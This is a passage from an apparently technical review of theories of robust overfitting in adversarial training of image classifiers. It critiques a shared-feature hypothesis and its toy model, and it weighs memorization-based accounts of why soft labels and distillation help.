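| 0.4 | none ($t = 0$) | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 0.4 | equal ($t = 1$) | 71.4% | 57.4% |

Under the stronger attack, shared features make the true class more likely to outscore each wrong class, but they lower the classifier's accuracy by about eight points. When $t = 0$, the two wrong classes always have the same logit, so the true class outscores both or neither. With shared features, the two logits can differ. Each wrong class then outscores the true class less often, but the two do so on different pictures, and the classifier is wrong if either one does.

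The turning point is exactly $\epsilon_0$. When $t$ is close to zero, a small increase in $t$ changes accuracy in proportion to the average of $\min(B_2, B_3)$, which is $\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. A little weight on shared features therefore improves accuracy when $\epsilon$ is below $\epsilon_0$ and reduces it when $\epsilon$ is above, whatever the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The same expression determines whether training gives shared features any weight, so in this model training drops them at the threshold where they stop improving accuracy.

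Below the threshold, training does slightly underuse the shared features. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, training leads to $t \approx 0.53$ and a robust accuracy of about 92.0%, while the best possible accuracy is about 92.3%, at $t \approx 0.75$. This gap of about a third of a percentage point is too small to match the hypothesis that the network abandons shared features it still needs.

### Label smoothing in the model

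Wei and colleagues then replace the one-hot loss with a smoothed one. For a picture of class 1 it is

$$(1-\beta)\big[\max(f_2, f_3) - f_1\big] - \frac{\beta}{2}(f_2 + f_3)$$

where $\beta$, which must be below 1/3, sets the amount of smoothing. They mean this to stand in for knowledge distillation as well, on the grounds that the two wrong classes are symmetric and so a teacher would treat them alike on average. On individual pictures it need not, since one with an unusually large $S_{12}$ looks more like class 2 than class 3.

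Minimizing the smoothed loss gives

$$w_2^{\mathrm{LS}} = \frac{\mu - (1-\beta)(2\epsilon + \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})}{\lambda}$$

as long as this is positive. Theorem 3 follows: the threshold moves up from $\epsilon_0$ to $\epsilon_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu}{1-\beta} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$. Corollary 1 adds that below $\epsilon_1$ the weight on shared features is always larger than with one-hot labels. In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold rises from 0.359 to about 0.415. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the shared weight rises from 0.318 to 0.386, and at $\epsilon = 0.4$ from zero to 0.026.

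The theorem also places $\epsilon_1$ below $\mu/2$, but this holds only if $\mu\beta/(1-\beta) < \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. With $\beta = 0.25$ the formula gives 0.526, which is outside the model's range, so training never drops shared features. This slip does not affect the argument.

A more serious problem is the last term of the loss, which directly rewards high logits for the wrong classes. Shared features raise those logits and exclusive features of the true class don't affect them, so the loss nearly guarantees a larger $w_2$. The usual cross-entropy loss has no such reward, with or without smoothing. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. *MaxSup* (2025), a study of label smoothing in ordinary training, rewrites the usual smoothed loss in terms of logits and finds that smoothing adds a penalty on the logit of the true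 class.

The reward is easy to remove. Replacing the smoothed loss with

$$\max(f_2, f_3) - (1-\beta)f_1 - \frac{\beta}{2}(f_2 + f_3)$$

makes it depend only on differences between logits, as cross-entropy does. Against the same attack, the best weight on shared features becomes $\big((1-\beta)(\mu - 2\epsilon) - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}\big)/\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. This is smaller than the weight with one-hot labels. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ it is 0.258 instead of 0.318, and the threshold falls to about 0.343. Smoothing now discourages shared features, the reverse of Theorem 3.

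This substitute is still not cross-entropy, so the reversal does not show that label smoothing harms shared features in real networks. In the earlier example with automobiles, trucks and frogs, which used cross-entropy, smoothing removed most of the penalty for relying on wheels. But a result that reverses after such a small correction is weak support for the claim about soft labels.

Preserving shared features does not always help in the model. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the original smoothed loss gives $w_1 = 0.22$ and $w_2 = 0.026$. The chance that the correct class scores higher than both other classes is then about 64.8%, slightly below the 65.5% for one-hot training.

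### No training set and no passage of time

Robust overfitting cannot occur in the model because training minimizes the average loss over the whole distribution of pictures. In effect, the classifier trains on unlimited data, so training pictures do not differ from new ones.

Wei and colleagues adapted their distribution from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which also minimizes the loss over a whole distribution. In that paper's model, one feature agrees with the label, for example, 95% of the time, and many others are only weakly related to it. Together the weak features allow almost perfect accuracy on clean data, but a small attack can make all of them point to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues wanted to show that this conflict between accuracy and robustness remains even with infinite data, so it made sense for them to minimize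 over the whole distribution. The same choice doesn't suit a theory of overfitting, because a model trained on infinite data doesn't overfit.

The model also has no early and late stages of training. Theorem 1 compares the final weights for different values of $\epsilon$, not the weights at different times in one network's training. If both weights start at zero and training follows the gradient in very small steps, each weight equals its final value multiplied by $1 - e^{-\lambda s}$, where $s$ is training time. Below the threshold, the ratio $w_2/w_1$ and CAS therefore stay constant throughout training. Above it, $w_2$ stays at zero. The network never learns shared features and then forgets them in either case.

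Simple models can do better on both counts. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) follows the course of adversarial training for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved that linear models can show robust overfitting when they learn from a limited sample. In one simulation, they adversarially trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features each. Stopping early gave better robust accuracy than training to the end, even though all the labels were correct.

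Their analysis of linear regression helps explain why. A model that fits a small sample exactly puts some weight on directions that have nothing to do with the right answer. An attacker can exploit this weight, so it does more harm under attack than on clean data. Penalizing large weights reduces it but makes the fit in the right direction slightly worse. If the attack is strong enough, the benefit outweighs the loss.

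*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) models both a training set and successive stages of learning. Each example has one patch with a signal for its class and other patches of random noise. Li and Li prove that a two-layer network first learns part of the signal, then nearly stops learning it because the attacker can remove almost all of it, and finally memorizes the noise in each training example. The trained network makes almost no errors on clean test data or attacked training data, but it gets at least about half of the attacked test data wrong.

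In Li and Li's simulation, the network classified every attacked training example correctly but only 17.5% of the attacked test examples. The attack was strong enough to erase the signal entirely, so poor robust accuracy on new data was unavoidable. The network also keeps the part of the signal it has learned. Li and Li therefore explain a large gap between training and test accuracy better than they explain why test accuracy first peaks and then falls.

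Both theories use only two classes in the parts that concern classification, so shared features in the sense of Wei and colleagues cannot play a role in them. A limited training set is enough to produce robust overfitting without shared features. With ten or a hundred classes, losing shared features could still make the overfitting worse, but showing this would require a model with at least three classes, a limited training set and enough weights to memorize that set.

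## Soft labels and competing explanations

Wei and colleagues argue that soft labels help adversarial training by letting a network keep the features its classes share. A rival explanation, which now has more direct evidence, is that soft labels stop the network from memorizing training images it cannot learn any other way.

### What a teacher's label changes

The distillation loss has one term for the one-hot label and another for the teacher's output. If the temperature is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler term takes its usual direction, the two terms amount to training on a single mixed label. Write $y_k$ for the one-hot label, $q_k$ for the teacher's probability for class $k$ and $p_k$ for the student's. The mixed label $t_k$ and the gradient of the loss for the student's logit $f_k$ are then

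$$t_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \lambda\,q_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde{\ell}}{\partial f_k} = p_k - t_k$$

Training raises a class's logit when the student's probability for that class is below the label and lowers it when the probability is above. The logit stops changing when the probability matches the label, which can happen with a soft label but not with a one-hot label, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly 1.

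The earlier toy network shows how a teacher's label could let a student keep using wheels, as Wei and colleagues argue. On a picture of an automobile, the version that uses both wheels and the roof gives automobile 86.7%, truck 11.7% and frog 1.6%. The loss pushes the roof's strength up by $t_{\text{automobile}} - p_{\text{automobile}}$. Wheels raise two logits, and because the probabilities add up to one, the push on their strength is $p_{\text{frog}} - t_{\text{frog}}$.

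| Label (automobile / truck / frog) | Push on roof | Push on wheels |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot: 100 / 0 / 0 | +0.133 | +0.016 |
| From a teacher: 90 / 10 / 0 | +0.033 | +0.016 |
| Label smoothing: 90 / 5 / 5 | +0.033 | −0.034 |

The teacher's label strengthens wheels only indirectly. It weakens the push toward using the roof, so frog keeps more of its probability and the network still needs wheels. Label smoothing weakens that push by the same amount, but it also pushes the network away from using wheels, because the smoothed label assigns equal probabilities to truck and frog, while wheels make the network's predictions for them unequal. With enough training on the smoothed label, this network would stop using wheels altogether.

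In this example, even the one-hot label slightly increases the weight on wheels. A network would lose that feature only through something like weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight that the loss does not maintain. Wei and colleagues did train with weight decay, so this doesn't rule out their hypothesis, but it is more accurate to say that the loss stops supporting shared features than that it penalizes them. The example leaves out the attacker and any noise in the features.

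To test their account, Wei and colleagues trained a network with distillation and compared its best and last checkpoints. The two cosine matrices looked very similar, and there was no large gap in CAS. With one-hot labels, CAS had fallen steeply. This matches their hypothesis, but it is again only a correlation.

The link between soft labels and high CAS also follows partly from how CAS is defined. A student that has learned to assign some probability to "truck" for pictures of automobiles must have automobile features that align with the truck weights, which tends to make the two classes' attribution vectors more similar. A high CAS may therefore show only that the student has fitted its labels.

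The experiment covers distillation but not label smoothing. Wei and colleagues do not list the teacher, weight $\lambda$ or temperature among their training settings, although the choice of teacher matters a great deal.

### Labels with and without class relations

*Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) notes that at a temperature of 1, distilling from a teacher that gives every class the same probability is equivalent to label smoothing. Anything more that a real teacher adds must come from how its labels differ from uniform ones. A teacher can rank truck above frog for a picture of an automobile, and it can be more confident on some pictures than on others. Wei and colleagues' account relies on the first difference, the ranking of the wrong classes.

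In ordinary training, that ranking does seem to matter. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that label smoothing made teachers more accurate, but their students did no better than students trained with label smoothing and no teacher, and sometimes did worse. The proposed explanation is that smoothing erases the relative sizes of the teacher's logits, which contain the information about similar classes.

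A year before Wei and colleagues, *Soften to Defend* (2024) attributed the success of distillation in adversarial training to the relations between classes that a student learns from its teacher. It proposes refining labels without a teacher and with no added overhead. The method's success would not show that class relations are why soft labels work, because refined labels are also less confident than one-hot labels.

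A simple control would separate these possibilities by training one student on a teacher's labels and another on the same labels with the probabilities of the wrong classes shuffled. Shuffling keeps the teacher's confidence on every picture but destroys the class relations. If Wei and colleagues are right, the second student should overfit much more than the first. Their experiments do not include this comparison, and Theorem 3 cannot replace it because the theorem models distillation as uniform smoothing.

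### Memorization as the cause

Before 2025, researchers had other explanations for why soft labels help. Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang attributed robust overfitting to label noise. In their account, an attack changes a picture enough that its original one-hot label no longer quite matches it, and a network trained for long enough learns this error too. A soft label is closer to the correct label for the changed picture.

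In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Yinpeng Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed that deep networks have enough capacity to memorize the adversarial examples in a training set, and studied how this affects robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues cite the paper for *temporal ensembling*, which uses a network's own earlier predictions as soft labels. They suggest that temporal ensembling works by preserving shared features, but it would also discourage memorization, since the network made its early predictions before it had memorized much.

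Li and Li, also at ICML 2025, gave another reason why training might end in memorization. A fairly simple network can classify clean pictures well and memorize the attacked training pictures, but a classifier that is robust on new pictures may have to be far more complex.

This leaves open which images cause the damage. Lee and Chung (2026) give an answer in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which starts from the puzzling finding that a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student.

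Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, with ten random starts for each of six methods: standard adversarial training, TRADES and distillation from four different teachers. They took each network at its most robust epoch and attacked every training picture. For ResNet-18, all 60 networks classified the same 21,899 of the 50,000 pictures correctly and the same 5,217 incorrectly. Lee and Chung call the second group *robustly unlearnable*. When they reconstructed pictures from a network's internal features, those from the first group showed clear shapes, while the unlearnable ones looked like noise or distorted fragments.

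They argue that the unlearnable pictures need robust features that the network is too small to represent. The number of unlearnable pictures falls from 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, to 1,559 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. However, a larger network may also have memorized more of its training set by its best epoch, which would lower the number even if its features were no better.

Their proof uses a two-layer network and two classes. Each picture has one patch with a signal and several patches of noise. Most pictures carry a signal $u$ that the student can learn, and a few carry a signal $v$ that Lee and Chung prevent it from using. The student always learns $u$ first. If every picture carries $u$, the loss then becomes too small for the student to learn the noise, and robust test error goes to zero. If a few carry $v$, the loss on them stays high until the student memorizes their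 noise. An attacker can use this memorized noise to overpower $u$ on new pictures, and robust test error is then about one half or more.

Li and Li's model had a similar sequence, but their attacker could erase the signal. In Lee and Chung's model, the signal remains after the attack, and the order of learning suggests a period of good robustness before the decline, which is closer to robust overfitting in practice.

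In the formula $p_k - t_k$, the teacher supplies the target $t_k$. Suppose a student gives the correct class of an unlearnable picture a probability of only 10%. A one-hot label pushes that class's logit up with a strength of 0.90, and a confident teacher does nearly the same. A teacher that spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes applies no push, so the student isn't driven to memorize the picture. Label smoothing that mixes in 10% of a uniform distribution only lowers the push to 0.81. On this account, uniform smoothing should do much less to prevent overfitting than a teacher that is uncertain about the unlearnable pictures.

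### Lee and Chung's experiments

Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of only the unlearnable pictures. A ResNet-18 still fit the shuffled labels with nearly 100% robust accuracy, which it can only have done by memorizing the pictures, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable pictures made the network much worse. The correct labels of the unlearnable pictures therefore don't seem to help the network on new pictures.

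They also built training sets in which unlearnable pictures replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. With one-hot labels or a confident teacher, overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable pictures. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student had not learned some of the pictures.

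Another comparison used two public models as teachers for five distillation methods. Lee and Chung measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable pictures as entropy, which is zero for a one-hot output and about 2.30 for ten equal probabilities.

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on unlearnable pictures | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's own robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 66.1% | 57.7% |
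| Students' final robust accuracy (AutoAttack), average | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Students' drop from best to last checkpoint, average | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The less robust teacher produced students that were about ten points more robust. The teacher mattered far more than the method. The drop was between 5.06 and 8.04 points for every method with the confident teacher, and at most 0.71 points with the uncertain one. Across a wider set of 19 public models, a student's robustness correlated negatively with its teacher's robustness and positively with its teacher's entropy on the unlearnable pictures.

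These two teachers differ in more than their entropy on hard pictures, since the uncertain one was itself distilled and may give softer labels on every picture. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a teacher's confidence matters than it is about which pictures it matters for. The experiment with different shares of unlearnable pictures is better evidence on the second point.

### Weighing the two accounts

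Much of this evidence fits both explanations. The confident teacher's labels have an entropy of 0.059, about that of a label with 99% of its probability on one class, so they are nearly one-hot. Such labels would neither discourage memorization nor give the truck class much probability. Lee and Chung's networks trained with one-hot labels lost a net 6.9 points between the best and last checkpoints, close to the 7.23 points lost by the confident teacher's students.

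The same goes for self-distillation. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 and used its best and last checkpoints as separate teachers for new networks of the same design. The best checkpoint reduced overfitting in the student and the last one made it worse. Wei and colleagues would attribute the difference to the best checkpoint using far more shared features, while Lee and Chung would attribute it to that checkpoint not yet having memorized the unlearnable images. If "worse" means worse than with one-hot labels, neither account explains it well, since even an overfitted teacher's labels should be at least as soft as one-hot ones.

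Lee and Chung also found that, on average, 10.21% of test pictures were classified correctly under attack at the best checkpoint but wrongly at the last, while 3.30% changed from wrong to correct. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still correctly classified over 95% of the pictures that had lost their robustness. Lee and Chung conclude that the network keeps the meaningful features of these pictures and loses only its safety margin. But we cannot tell from clean accuracy which features the network still uses under attack. A network that had dropped wheels and relied on the roof would also recognize an untouched automobile and fail once an attacker disturbed the roof.

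The uncertain teacher is harder to fit into Wei and colleagues' account. If Lee and Chung use natural logarithms, as is usual, its average entropy of 1.882 is higher than the 1.79 of a label spread evenly over all six animal classes. Its labels on the unlearnable pictures are therefore spread over many classes rather than concentrated on a similar pair such as automobile and truck, which leaves little room for information about how classes are related. Its labels on the other pictures may still contain that information.

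The experiments with the training set also support memorization as the explanation. With shuffled labels, some automobiles are labelled as frogs, which should disrupt learning of the features automobiles share with trucks, yet the curve did not change. Wei and colleagues could answer that the other 90% of the pictures kept their one-hot labels, so the usual pressure against shared features remained. The effect of changing the share of unlearnable pictures is harder for them to explain. On their account, overfitting starts once the network has fitted most of its pictures well, which should happen sooner when the pictures are easy. Overfitting should therefore be at least as bad without unlearnable pictures, but Lee and Chung found that it grew as they added more.

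Lee and Chung's account does not easily explain why larger networks overfitted about as much as smaller ones in Rice and colleagues' experiments. WideResNet-34-10 has fewer than a third as many unlearnable pictures as ResNet-18, so if the account is right, it should overfit noticeably less. Perhaps fewer such pictures can cause as much overfitting in a larger network, but Lee and Chung's theorems do not predict how the effect depends on network size.

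Wei and colleagues also allow for memorization, so the explanations are not exclusive. Memorized noise is specific to one image, and therefore to one class. Adding it to the features would probably make the attribution vectors of different classes less similar, so memorization alone could lower CAS. In *On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024) traced robust overfitting mostly to the later layers and removed it by constraining how those layers train. CAS is measured in the later layers, but memorization could happen there too.

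Self-distillation could be used to test the two explanations against each other. One student would get the best checkpoint's soft labels on the 5,217 unlearnable pictures and one-hot labels on the rest, and a second student would get the reverse. The first student should avoid most of the overfitting if memorization of the unlearnable pictures is the main cause, while the second should avoid most of it if the main cause is the loss of shared features.

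### The balance between attacker and trainer

Yisen Wang's group had proposed another explanation at NeurIPS 2023, viewing adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. Cutting the learning rate makes the trainer better able to fit the data, while the attacker's strength stays the same. The trainer then memorizes non-robust features in the training images, and these features do not help on attacked test images.

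The 2023 account is partly consistent with the 2025 paper and fills a gap in it by explaining why overfitting begins just after the learning rate falls. It also offers a simpler reason why overfitting eases at very large bounds, namely that a stronger attacker restores the balance. In the 2023 account, the network comes to rely on non-robust features late in training, whereas the 2025 paper says it relies on class-specific robust ones. Both could happen at once, but Wei and colleagues cite the earlier paper without working out how the two explanations fit together, and their mathematical model leaves out non-robust features.

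The explanations conflict more sharply over catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in fast adversarial training. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network forgetting shared features, which they hypothesize happens because forgetting them lowers the training loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes an experiment that saved a network's weights, and a running average of them, every 100 batches. The weights drifted in directions that barely changed the training loss, and the network continued to resist the single-step attack used in training. If the drift barely changes the loss, a lower loss can hardly be its cause, and the very low CAS after the collapse is more likely a consequence of the collapse than its cause.

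### Reception

Wei and colleagues suggested several uses for their idea, such as choosing synthetic training images according to how classes relate, or designing network parts that favour shared features. No tests of these uses, or independent tests of the hypothesis, appear to have been published yet. Lee and Chung study the same decline in the same kind of network with the same learning-rate schedule, but they do not cite Wei and colleagues' paper.

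Nobody seems to have measured CAS on Lee and Chung's teachers and students either, though it would be easy with the code both groups have released. The students of the confident teacher, which lose about seven points of robust accuracy, would be the most informative case. If their CAS stayed high throughout, that would count against the hypothesis, as it would with TRADES.
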